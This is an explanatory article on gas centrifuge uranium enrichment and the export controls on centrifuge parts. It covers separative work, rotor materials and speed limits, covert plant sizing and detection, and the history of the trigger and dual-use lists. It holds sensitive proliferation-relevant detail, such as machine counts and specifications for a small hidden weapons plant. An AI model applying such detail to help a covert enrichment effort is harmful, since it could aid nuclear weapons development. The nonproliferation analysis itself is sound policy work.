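# Export controls on gas centrifuge parts as a substitute for finding enrichment plants

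## Why centrifuge plants are hard to find and why suppliers turned to their parts

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from the more common uranium-238. Rows of centrifuges make fuel for power stations, and the same machines can make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. From the 1970s onwards, the governments of countries that manufacture centrifuge parts began to restrict and monitor foreign sales of them, partly because a centrifuge plant is very hard to find if a state decides to hide it, but the state must still obtain the parts. Export control thus became a partial substitute for detection. How well it worked interests more people now that the United States and some of its allies restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them.

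### Enrichment in brief

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Enrichment raises that share. Engineers first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at modest temperatures. Because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, they then use the slight difference in mass to separate them. A centrifuge yields two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer (the tails). A single machine enriches too little to be useful, so engineers connect many in a cascade. Machines side by side form a stage and increase the flow, and stages in series increase the enrichment.

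The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit, or SWU, and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Making 25 kg of product at 90 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes about 4,800 SWU and about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium. Twenty-five kilograms is a sensible quantity to use because R. Scott Kemp, one of the three authors, told students at MIT in 2025 that the 12 kg or so in the university's research reactor is about half a critical mass. A plant of 5,000 SWU a year is therefore a fair model of a small hidden plant that makes material for roughly one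 bomb a year. Such a plant is tiny by commercial standards. A single large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, 28 times as much, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

### Why diffusion plants stood out

Until the 1970s nearly all enrichment used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride against a barrier full of microscopic pores. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they hit the barrier and pass through it slightly more often. The separation factor is the relative abundance of uranium-235 in the richer stream divided by that in the poorer one. Wood and colleagues give a factor of at most 1.004 for diffusion, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges.

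That gap compounds with each stage. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold, which takes nearly 1,800 steps at diffusion's factor of 1.004 and 27 at a centrifuge's factor of 1.3. Real cascades need more stages because each stage sends part of its gas back down. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass 1983), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put a diffusion cascade for weapon-grade uranium at more than 3,500 stages. Wood and colleagues put the figure for even first-generation centrifuges at 30 to 40.

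Each diffusion stage also needs its own compressor, cooler and barrier. The result was K-25, which the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. Kemp writes that it covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people, used three times as much electricity as Detroit and could supply about 20 weapons a year. About 2,500 centrifuges could now do the same work in a hall the size of a school gymnasium. This comparison slightly overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because it implies machines of about 40 SWU a year each. The World Nuclear Association gives 40 to 100 for European machines, but a state's first centrifuges would be much weaker.

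Electricity use shows the contrast at the scale of a hidden plant. Average power in kilowatts equals SWU a year times kilowatt-hours per SWU, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. For a plant of 5,000 SWU a year:

| Process | kWh per SWU | Average power | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | about 2,500 | about 1,430 kW | World Nuclear Association |
| Centrifuges of the early 1980s | 100 to 300 | 57 to 171 kW | Krass |
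| Modern centrifuges | about 50 | about 29 kW | World Nuclear Association |

A new programme would probably start with something like the machines in the middle row, so the realistic energy saving over diffusion is a factor of 8 to 25, not the factor of 50 that modern figures suggest. A small plant would still need little power. Kemp (2014) wrote in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that a plant for one bomb a year could run on a single diesel generator, and 171 kW is well within one generator's output. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reprints Kemp's passage.

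The 1.4 megawatt load in the top row is what an ordinary factory might draw, so it would not by itself reveal a plant. A small diffusion plant would have stood out mainly because of the industrial effort needed for thousands of stages and the concentration of heat. Wood and colleagues put the power density of a diffusion plant at 10,000 watts per square metre. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, close to the figure for a restaurant or canteen, and infrared imaging cannot distinguish it from neighbouring buildings. They estimate that a covert plant could fit into 500 square metres. At 160 watts per square metre, such a building would draw 80 kW, which is within the table's range for older machines.

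Leaks are the remaining physical clue, but centrifuges leak very little. The gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in through a crack before uranium gas leaks out. Some traces escape, but Wood and colleagues judge them undetectable beyond a few kilometres.

### Inspection without an address

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Wood and colleagues describe the premise as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors cannot stop a state from building a bomb, but they can alert other states early enough for them to act.

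Inspectors compare a state's reports on its facilities and stocks of nuclear material with what they find on site. If the state has not declared a plant, they have no records to check and no site to visit. Wider rights of access, such as those under the Additional Protocol that Iran signed in 2003, help only when somebody can tell inspectors where to go. Air sampling does not solve this problem. If a sampler can detect traces from three to five kilometres away, covering a country of Iran's size would take roughly 20,000 to 60,000 sampling points, and the samplers would need to stay in place throughout the search.

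A hidden plant may still be linked to declared ones by the uranium it consumes. If the operators feed it with low-enriched uranium taken from a declared site, the accounts at that site may show a loss, though Wood and colleagues warn that an operator might produce extra material and conceal it. Reactor-grade uranium is attractive feed because it has already received most of the separative work needed to make weapon-grade uranium. By their estimate, 1,968 centrifuges of Pakistan's first type, the P1, could turn it into 90 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year. They therefore suggest extending safeguards to natural uranium hexafluoride, starting at the factories that make it. This would be demanding because the quantities to be tracked are small. The 5.5 tonnes of uranium in the example above would fit in one standard transport cylinder, which holds 8.4 tonnes according to the World Nuclear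 Association. The measure would also miss any hexafluoride that a state makes in secret.

Intelligence agencies have done better than inspectors, but they have been slow. Kemp reviewed the record in his lecture. Libya's centrifuge programme escaped detection for 16 years, and China's escaped American detection for about 21. The United States did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the Soviets built their first plant. North Korea started its programme around 1984 and disclosed it 26 years later, in the course of diplomacy. Iran began in 1985, and American agencies found out around 1991 because they were already watching people involved in Iran's and Pakistan's programmes.

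These intervals somewhat overstate the technical difficulty. Libya's programme moved so slowly that for long periods there was little to discover, and in the Soviet case Kemp blames analysts who could not believe that Moscow had moved on from diffusion. But where he explains how a discovery came about, it came from either surveillance of people or a disclosure by the state itself. Nobody in those cases identified a running plant by its heat or emissions. Analysts can also know of a programme without knowing where its plants are. Iran's plant at Natanz became public only in August 2002, when non-government sources revealed it.

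### From whole machines to parts

American officials foresaw the problem. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a report from about fifty years earlier in which the contractor Union Carbide Nuclear Company judged that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult to build". Officials at the time added that a country would first have to solve complex technical problems.

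Suppliers first tried to keep centrifuges and the knowledge behind them at home. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, William Burr traces this policy to 1954, when the United States ruled against a Brazilian attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany, and to 1960, when the United States and its allies agreed to make centrifuge work secret. Suppliers could not realistically abandon the technology, because it turned out to be the cheapest way to make reactor fuel as well as the most convenient way to make a first bomb.

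Secrecy lasted about fifteen years. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, then working in the Netherlands for the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium Urenco, copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. Governments could not recall the drawings, but they could still interfere with purchases of the parts they described.

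A centrifuge plant can fit in a small building, but it needs a great many machines because each does very little work. Krass calculated the output of a model centrifuge at about 15 SWU a year, so a plant producing 5,000 SWU a year would need some 330 of them. A plant using the cruder P1 would need many more. Wood and colleagues estimate that 5,904 P1 machines could make a little over 90 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, which by proportion means about 1,600 machines for 25 kg a year. Every machine needs a rotor (the thin-walled cylinder that spins), bearings and a motor, and some machines will break. A plant that looks like an ordinary workshop from the air may therefore have required orders for thousands of identical, unusually precise parts, along with the special metal to make them. Supplier states eventually published two lists of items they would watch, the trigger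 list for specifically nuclear goods and the dual-use list for goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

### Denial, delay and procurement signals

As early as 1983, Krass considered a state that owns a commercial plant and secretly adds a small one to reach weapon grade. He wrote that importing significant components would carry "a high risk of detection and possible frustration". An export control can produce either of these effects without the other.

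Frustration, usually called denial, means preventing the buyer from obtaining a part. Denial is complete if the part is indispensable and the buyer can neither find another seller nor make it at home. In that case no plant is built, so there is nothing to detect. If denial is incomplete, officials who refuse a licence and hear no more cannot tell whether the buyer gave up or went to a less careful supplier.

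Controls that fail to stop a programme may still delay it. Delay is the extra time the programme takes because of the controls. Nobody can observe how long it would have taken without them, so every claim about delay rests on a comparison with something that did not happen. The benefit of delay is easier to state. It gives intelligence work longer to expose a hidden programme, even when the controls themselves reveal nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence work of all kinds has a 10 percent chance of exposing the programme in any given year. A programme that needs five years then has a 41 percent chance of exposure before it finishes, and one that controls have stretched to eight years has a 57 percent chance. This gain shrinks if the programme responds to shortages by going quiet, since it is then less likely to attract notice in any one year, and Libya's sixteen years are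 a reason to take that possibility seriously.

A procurement signal is information about a hidden programme that comes from what it tries to buy. Of the three effects, only this one can substitute for finding the plant, because it shows that a programme exists, while denial and delay make that knowledge less urgent. The substitute is rarely complete. An analyst can learn the buyer, the type of part and the quantity from an order, and may be able to work out the plant's scale from the quantity, but the delivery address often belongs to a trading company and doesn't show where the plant is. Even a partial lead is useful because centrifuge plants are so hard to find. Air sampling is useless across a whole country, but it becomes practical once an invoice or shipping record has narrowed the search to one town.

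The effects can also conflict. Refusing a sale denies the programme the part but warns the buyer that somebody is watching, while allowing the sale under observation keeps the information coming but gives the programme the part. Both approaches assume that the programme buys abroad. Kemp argued in 2014 that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controllable materials. A state that did so would place no foreign orders for suppliers to refuse or their governments to trace.

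## Engineering evidence on which parts limit a centrifuge

Kemp's claim that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge depends on the word "basic". A component chokepoint is a part, material or machine that a programme needs and that few suppliers can provide. Physics can establish what a programme needs, because it separates the parts that every centrifuge must have from those that only improve it.

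### Why speed and length matter

The governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules describe the machine in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), which contain the trigger list. The rotor, 75 to 650 mm across, spins upright in a vacuum with its wall moving at about 300 metres per second or more, which is not far below the speed of sound in air. The spin presses the uranium hexafluoride against the wall, and the heavier molecules crowd there slightly more than the lighter ones. Wood and colleagues give the separation factor that this produces between the axis and the wall:

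α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v²/2RT]

M₂ and M₁ are the molecular weights of the heavier and lighter gas, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the factor is about 1.06 at 300 m/s and 1.16 at 490 m/s. Designers multiply this effect by making the gas circulate slowly along the rotor, so that the lighter isotope collects at the top and the heavier at the bottom. The difference between the two ends is then much larger than the difference between axis and wall, so whole machines reach the factors of 1.2 to 1.5 given earlier.

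The physicist Paul Dirac worked out the most separative work that any centrifuge could do:

δU(max) = (π/2) · L · ρ_gas·D · (ΔM·v²/2RT)²

L is the length of the rotor, ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, and ρ_gas·D is the density of the gas times its diffusion coefficient, which the designer can do little to change. In the formula, output is proportional to length and to the fourth power of speed, and does not depend on diameter. Real machines fall short of this limit because the circulation inside them is never ideal. Wood and colleagues report that output in practice varies with something closer to the square of speed. A rotor that spins 10 percent faster therefore does about 21 percent more work, compared with 46 percent more under Dirac's limit. In either case, a designer who wants more from each machine has to make the rotor faster or longer, so the parts that limit speed and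 length are the ones to look at first.

### The rotor and its material

A spinning cylinder tries to burst. In a thin wall the stress equals the density of the material times the square of the wall speed, and the wall fails when that stress reaches the tensile strength. To a first approximation, then, the maximum wall speed is

v(max) = √(σ/ρ)

where σ is the tensile strength and ρ is the density of the wall. Making the wall thicker does not help, because the extra material has to hold its own extra weight. Nor does changing the diameter. Only a stronger or lighter material raises the ceiling, which is why the trigger list describes rotors by the materials they contain.

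The list's thresholds can be used to estimate the speed limit for each material. The list names aluminium alloys capable of a strength of 0.46 gigapascals (GPa) or more, and maraging steel, a very strong steel, capable of 1.95 GPa or more. The table uses densities of 2,800 and 8,100 kg per cubic metre for the two metals. For fibres, the list gives a specific strength of 76,200 metres, the length of fibre that could hang from one end before breaking under its own weight. Multiplying that length by the acceleration of gravity and taking the square root gives a limit of about 865 m/s. However, a rotor can't be built from bare fibre. If carbon fibres fill 60 percent of the wall, resin fills the rest and every fibre runs around the circumference, the limit drops to about 720 m/s.

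| Wall material, at the list's threshold | Maximum wall speed | Output per metre, if it follows the square of speed | Output per metre, if it follows the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloy | about 405 m/s | 1 | 1 |
| Maraging steel | about 490 m/s | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Carbon fibre in resin | about 720 m/s | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The last two columns compare each material with aluminium, but the figures are less precise than they look because working rotors run below their ceilings by margins that vary between designs. The ranking is still informative. Carbon fibre changes the economics far more than maraging steel, which gives perhaps 50% more output than aluminium for a rotor of the same length. A programme with enough floor space could match the gain from steel by building more aluminium machines.

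A rotor's maximum speed rises only with the square root of its material's strength. A material 10 percent weaker than the threshold lowers the maximum speed by about 5 percent and the output by about 10 percent. The thresholds therefore separate better rotors from worse ones, and none of them marks a point at which a centrifuge becomes possible.

All three materials have large markets outside enrichment. Aircraft makers use high-strength aluminium, aerospace and tooling firms use maraging steel, and carbon fibre goes into aircraft, wind turbines and sports equipment. A finished rotor tube is stronger evidence of a centrifuge than the material it is made from, because few other products need such a thin, precisely made cylinder. The Nuclear Suppliers Group notes that manufacturers must make rotating parts to very close tolerances to keep the assembly balanced. The gas can also upset that balance.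 If the pressure at the wall rises too far, the uranium hexafluoride condenses there and the rotor crashes, so a machine holds only a few grams of gas at a time.

### Long rotors and bellows

The other way to raise output is to lengthen the rotor, but a long tube bends most easily at certain natural frequencies, and a rotor that turns at one of them can shake itself apart. Doubling a rotor's length doubles its output in Dirac's formula, but it also cuts the lowest of these frequencies to a quarter, because that frequency falls with the square of the length.

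A short rotor, called subcritical, reaches its working speed before it meets the first of these resonances. A longer, supercritical rotor has to pass through at least one resonance every time it starts or stops. According to Wood and colleagues, one way to get it through is to build the rotor from several short tubes joined by bellows, short flexible sections that damp the bending while the rotor accelerates. A subcritical rotor doesn't need bellows because it has no resonance to cross.

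Metal bellows are common in pipework, valves and vacuum equipment. Centrifuge bellows, however, must flex while moving at the speed of the rotor wall, so the strength-to-density limit applies to them too. The list includes the same group of materials for bellows as for rotor tubes. A machine with aluminium tubes can therefore have maraging steel bellows.

Bellows are an old solution. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held in the Soviet Union after the Second World War, worked on the Soviet centrifuge. He recalled that his team learned in 1952 to join short rotors with bellows and ran six 3-metre machines for more than 1,000 hours, according to an article by the proliferation analyst Jack Boureston in Nuclear Engineering International.

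### End caps, baffle and bearings

Two discs, the end caps, close the rotor and keep the gas in. The top cap usually carries part of the upper bearing, and the bottom cap carries the moving parts of the lower bearing and the motor. Another disc, the baffle, sits inside the rotor and shields the main chamber from the space where a fixed tube called a scoop draws gas off. Without a baffle, gas rushing past the scoop would disturb the circulation that separates the isotopes. Caps and baffles have hardly any use outside centrifuges, but a workshop that can make a balanced rotor tube has already solved most of the problems of making them.

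The upper bearing is a ring magnet fixed above the rotor. It attracts a second magnet or a piece of magnetic metal on the top cap, holding the rotor upright without contact. The bottom of the rotor stands on a hardened steel pivot with a rounded tip, which turns in a small cup mounted on a damper. Both bearings must keep friction very low and absorb small wobbles. Loudspeakers, electric motors and sensors also contain ring magnets, and clocks and electricity meters have long used small pivots, but centrifuges require more precise versions of both.

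Unlike bellows, bearings once determined whether centrifuges worked at all. The American physicist Jesse Beams separated chlorine isotopes by centrifuge in 1934 by spinning the rotor in a vacuum, which insulated it from outside heat and kept the gas from remixing. His team separated uranium isotopes in 1941, but the wartime bomb project abandoned the method. Wood and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of reliable bearings for very high speeds. Zippe solved the problem in the Soviet Union by combining a pivot below with a magnet above. His magnets were an aluminium-nickel type, ordinary for the 1950s. After his release he repeated the work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, and from then on the difficulty was largely in knowing the arrangement and being able to make it well.

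Beams's vacuum still requires two simple parts. A rigid casing surrounds the rotor, and a grooved cylinder, called a molecular pump, keeps stray gas from building up around it.

### Motor and frequency converter

A ring of fixed windings beneath the rotor produces a rotating magnetic field, which pulls the bottom cap around with it. The motor is synchronous, meaning that the rotor keeps step with the alternating current. With the simplest winding it makes one turn for each cycle of the supply. The number of turns a second is

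f = v/(πd)

where d is the diameter of the rotor. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). On a 50 Hz supply, even the widest rotor on the trigger list, at 650 mm, would have a wall speed of only about 100 m/s, a third of the speed at which the list's description begins. If output follows the square of speed, such a machine would do about a ninth of the work. To reach 300 m/s the same rotor needs about 147 Hz, and the narrowest one, at 75 mm, needs about 1,270 Hz. Motors with more poles do not solve the problem, because they need a still higher frequency for the same number of turns.

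Every practical centrifuge plant therefore needs frequency converters, which are power supplies that convert mains current to a higher and very steady frequency. Textile machinery and high-speed machine tools also use them. Centrifuge motors need little power because a rotor in a vacuum loses little energy once it is up to speed. The list's entry for these motors starts at 40 volt-amperes, about the draw of an old-fashioned light bulb.

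A centrifuge's power supply needs a steady frequency more than high power, because the rotor's speed follows the frequency, including any error in it. Stress rises with the square of speed, so a frequency 10 percent too high puts 21 percent more stress on the rotor wall. A frequency that is too low can bring a supercritical rotor back to a resonance. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, later exploited this dependence on frequency.

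### Which parts are chokepoints

A short aluminium centrifuge needs a rotor tube, caps, a baffle, scoops, bearings, a casing, a vacuum, a motor and a converter. The magnetically suspended machine that Zippe's team first built had a rotor less than a third of a metre long. Such a machine doesn't need maraging steel or bellows, so two of the best-known controlled items are not essential to building a centrifuge.

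A centrifuge's output depends heavily on its rotor. Boureston puts Urenco's early subcritical machines, made of aluminium or steel, at one SWU a year or less, and its supercritical carbon-fibre machines at close to 100. American machines with very large rotors produced more. Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future* gives about 200 SWU a year for those the Department of Energy built and operated, and well over 300 in later demonstrations. The small hidden plant described earlier, at 5,000 SWU a year, would need at least 5,000 of the simplest machines, about 50 of Urenco's best, or about 25 of the American machines rated at 200. Boureston estimates that the designs Khan saw in the Netherlands produced 2 to 5 SWU a year, which means the plant would need 1,000 to 2,500 of them. That range includes the figure of about 1,600 P1 centrifuges derived earlier from Wood and colleagues.

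Controls on high-performance materials can therefore force a state to build a larger plant without preventing it from building one. A programme limited to 1 SWU machines instead of 5 SWU machines needs five times as many magnets, motors and casings for the same output. If the state buys those parts abroad, it must place more orders, and each one is another chance for somebody to notice. If it makes them at home, it only needs more labour and floor space.

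Most of the parts that every centrifuge needs fall short on the second half of the definition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that the parts inside the casing that do not rotate, which include the magnetic bearing, the motor windings and the scoops, are "not difficult to fabricate" and contain no unique materials. It adds that a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". This supports monitoring trade in these parts, but it gives little reason to expect that refusing a sale would stop a programme.

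The rotor comes closest to being a chokepoint, since every centrifuge needs one and it is hard to make. But the scarce resource is the ability to shape and balance a thin tube, which depends more on machine tools and practice than on any one purchase. According to training slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, machine tools capable of making enrichment parts are used in virtually every national industry, from cars to household appliances. Wider access to precision machine tools and high-strength materials has allowed more and more countries to produce centrifuge parts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

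### What a particular state can make or buy

Engineering analysis can show what a centrifuge needs but not whether a given country has it. American officials recognized this early. One of the studies published by the National Security Archive sorted countries by industrial level and estimated that non-industrial ones, such as Cuba and Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, and would have trouble keeping the plant completely secret.

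Specialists still disagree about how much this matters. Kemp bases his view partly on the technical requirements of the 1960s machine and partly on the history of some twenty national programmes. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in the US Department of Energy's research archive, takes the opposite view of the countries that have caused most concern, holding that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit and questionable purchases abroad. The purchases are not in doubt, but they do not prove inability, since a state that could make a part in five years may still prefer to buy it this year. Kemp's argument is also incomplete, because showing that a state could build a centrifuge does not show how many years it would need.

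Libya shows that having the parts can mean little. It told inspectors that it had received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges in 1997, along with most of the components for another 200, and it later ordered 10,000 of the more advanced P2. It also imported equipment for a precision machine shop. According to Boureston, the components and the machine shop were still in their boxes when the IAEA examined them in January 2004. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back. He added that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. If he is right, the same export control will hinder a badly run programme most and a competent one least, and a government cannot tell from calculations about rotors which kind it faces.

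The physics also does not predict which design a state will choose. In 2003 and 2004 analysts disagreed about whether the aluminium centrifuges at Natanz had a single plain rotor tube or several tubes joined by bellows. Published descriptions now agree that they had several tubes. Iran had begun with drawings from Khan's network, and a programme that copies a design needs the parts that design uses. Iran therefore needed bellows, even though a centrifuge can be built without them.

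## How the control lists came to name these parts

In 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to keep centrifuge work secret. This protected drawings and research results, but it gave customs officers nothing to look for. A government that wants exporters to apply for licences has to publish a description of the goods, and for centrifuges that meant revealing part of what governments had tried to keep secret. Supplier states did not jointly publish a detailed list of the parts until 1984, and they started from an undefined phrase in a treaty.

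### The Zangger Committee and its trigger list

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970. Under Article III.2, a party may not supply a country without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce enriched uranium or plutonium, unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not define the phrase, as the Zangger Committee (2026) pointed out in a working paper for that year's review conference. An exporter could lose orders to a competitor whose government read the phrase more loosely, so suppliers had a commercial reason to agree on its meaning.

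Fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and their committee took his name. Its official history appears in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990). In August 1974 the committee completed two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. The equipment memorandum became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. For enrichment, the list had only a general heading for equipment especially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes, and an annex explained what the heading included.

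Under the committee's rules, a supplier must make sure that safeguards will apply at the facility that receives the equipment. This effectively bars sales to a hidden plant, since a state can't invite inspectors to a plant whose existence it denies. But for direct sales, the rule applies only to buyers outside the NPT, because states without nuclear weapons that join the treaty accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The rule therefore covered direct sales to Pakistan, which never joined, but not to Iraq, Iran or Libya, which were parties to the treaty and also pursued centrifuges in secret.

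### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the list of 1984

India's 1974 test of a nuclear device showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London. This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the Group's official history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Group brought together members of the Zangger Committee and suppliers then outside the NPT, including France. In 1978 it published its own guidelines, with a trigger list that drew on the committee's work.

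The committee was the first to list centrifuge parts in detail, in a new version of its annex that the IAEA published in February 1984. It attributed the change to technical progress in centrifuges over the previous decade. It added comparable detail on gaseous diffusion only in February 1990, although diffusion was the older process. This order is only weak evidence that suppliers worried most about plants they could not find, because the committee did not mention hidden plants when it explained the 1984 change.

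Supplier governments had no shared, detailed list of centrifuge parts until 1984. Khan took his blueprints to Pakistan in the 1970s, so Pakistan's purchases in those years are evidence about general controls and anything individual governments had added to them, not about the list. Iran started its programme in 1985, the year after the list appeared.

The Group, meanwhile, was inactive from 1978 to 1991, though its guidelines remained in place. According to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, the Group did not update its trigger list to match the committee's more detailed one until its revision of 1992 and 1993. For about eight years, then, the detailed description of centrifuge parts bound nobody outside the committee, even politically. France and China were not among the committee's 23 listed members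 in 1990, and China sold ring magnets to Pakistan in 1995.

### The dual-use list and its different test

Iraq bought materials and machines and set out to make the listed centrifuge parts itself, exposing a weakness in the controls that better descriptions of the parts could not have fixed. The Group's history, as the IAEA circulated it, refers to this case when it cites evidence from the early 1990s that a party to the NPT had bought dual-use goods outside the guidelines and used them to build trigger-list items.

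The Group responded at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992 with a second set of guidelines and a dual-use list, which VERTIC puts at about 65 items. Its members also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. That condition would not have stopped sales to Iraq, which had accepted such safeguards as a party to the NPT. In 1994 the Group therefore added a principle that a supplier should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer had signed.

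The trigger list covers items according to the purpose they were made for. A rotor tube belongs on it because its maker designed it for a centrifuge. The list is illustrative, so governments can apply the same test to items it does not mention. The dual-use list can't use this test, because the maker of a bar of steel may have had no particular customer in mind. It is definitive and describes goods in technical detail. The Group includes only goods that are both "significant" and "controllable". It leaves out electric cable, for example, which is essential to an enrichment plant, because no licensing office could supervise the world's trade in it.

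The table gives the entries for the five items that come up most often in centrifuge cases. The trigger-list entries come from the committee's latest text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). The dual-use entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). The Group has since issued a new edition, so the details of the dual-use entries may have changed.

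| Item | List and entry | Main threshold or description | Civil uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel | Dual-use, 2.C.11 | Capable of a strength of 1.95 GPa or more at 20 °C, except pieces with no dimension over 75 mm | Aerospace parts, tooling |
| Carbon fibre | Dual-use, 2.C.7 | Specific modulus (stiffness relative to weight) of 12.7 million metres or more, or specific strength of 235,000 metres or more | Aircraft, wind turbines, sports equipment |
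| Bellows | Trigger, 5.1.1(c) | Especially designed or prepared; 75 to 650 mm across, wall of 3 mm or less, high-strength material | Pipework, valves and vacuum equipment use other metal bellows |
| Ring magnets | Trigger, 5.1.2(a), within a magnetic bearing | Especially designed or prepared; very close alignment of the magnetic axis or specially uniform material | Loudspeakers, electric motors and sensors use other ring magnets |
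| Frequency converters for centrifuges | Trigger, 5.2.5 | Especially designed or prepared; 600 Hz or more, frequency control better than 0.2 percent | None by design |
| Other frequency converters | Dual-use, 3.A.1 | 40 volt-amperes or more, 600 Hz or more, frequency control better than 0.2 percent | Machine tools, vehicles, test equipment, variable-speed drives |

The two rows for frequency converters give identical frequency and stability figures, so two units with the same performance can fall on different lists depending on what their makers built them for. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a converter's frequency, even if the exporter disputes its purpose, so the dual-use entry covers converters whose purpose officials can't prove.

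The dual-use list treats carbon-fibre tubes similarly. Entry 2.A.3 covers thin-walled tubes of the listed fibre with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm and a wall of 12 mm or less, the same dimensions as a rotor tube on the trigger list. An exporter of such a tube needs a licence even if the tube is meant for a printing press. The 75 mm limit in the exemption for small pieces of maraging steel also seems to come from rotor dimensions, since the narrowest rotor on the trigger list has that diameter.

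Raw fibre is harder to specify narrowly. At a typical density of 1,800 kg per cubic metre, the stiffness threshold is about 224 GPa, which standard commercial grades of carbon fibre reach. The entry therefore covers much ordinary trade, and licensing officers have to look at the buyer to tell innocent orders from suspicious ones.

Ring magnets have no entry on the dual-use list. The trigger list describes a bearing assembly with a magnet suspended in a housing, and gives the magnet's typical properties. A government that wants to stop a shipment of loose magnets has to argue that somebody made them for centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges a wider difficulty with component parts in the notes to its dual-use list, where governments promise to "continue to seek a workable definition" of such parts.

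### Listing the machines that make the parts

The dual-use list also covers production equipment. A flow-forming machine uses rollers to shape metal into a thin-walled tube, and the list includes machines that have three or more rollers and can be fitted with computer control. Filament-winding machines wrap fibre into tubes, and the list covers those that coordinate movement in two or more axes and can wind tubes 75 to 650 mm across and at least 300 mm long. Balancing machines have two entries, one for flexible rotors at least 600 mm long and one for hollow cylindrical components. Other entries cover equipment for assembling and straightening rotors, and the dies that form bellows. The range of 75 to 650 mm recurs because suppliers defined some of this equipment by the centrifuge rotors it could make.

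Controls on such machines restrict a programme more than controls on parts do, because each machine makes many parts. Suppose a flow-forming machine makes five good rotor tubes per working day. In 320 working days it would make enough tubes for 1,600 simple rotors, roughly the number of P1 machines in the small plant described earlier. A programme that buys its tubes has to order all 1,600, while one that makes them may need only one machine. Refusing to export that machine therefore denies the programme every tube it would have made, rather than a single batch.

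This also answers part of Kemp's objection that a state making its own centrifuges would place no foreign orders. Such a state would order no parts, but it might still order machine tools and high-strength metal, as Iraq did. Controls would have no effect only if the state already had suitable tools.

The drawback is that a single mistake does much more harm. Officials who miss one shipment of tubes have another chance when the programme orders more, but if they miss one flow-forming machine, the programme can use it for years without buying anything that attracts attention. An order for one machine also reveals little about the size of the plant, whereas an order for 1,600 tubes shows it. And because ordinary factories buy the same machines, most licence applications for them are likely to be innocent.

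A capable buyer can copy the machines themselves. To guard against this, the guidelines have suppliers obtain a promise that the buyer will not use the equipment "or any replica thereof" for a nuclear explosive or in fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. A supplier can do little to check this promise if the copies are in a workshop it does not know about.

### Catch-all controls

Whatever threshold experts set, some useful goods will fall below it, and others will not be on the list at all. In 2004 the Group adopted a catch-all control, a rule that lets a government control the export of an unlisted item because of its suspected end use. Under paragraph 5 of the dual-use guidelines, governments should require a licence for any item that is or may be intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity".

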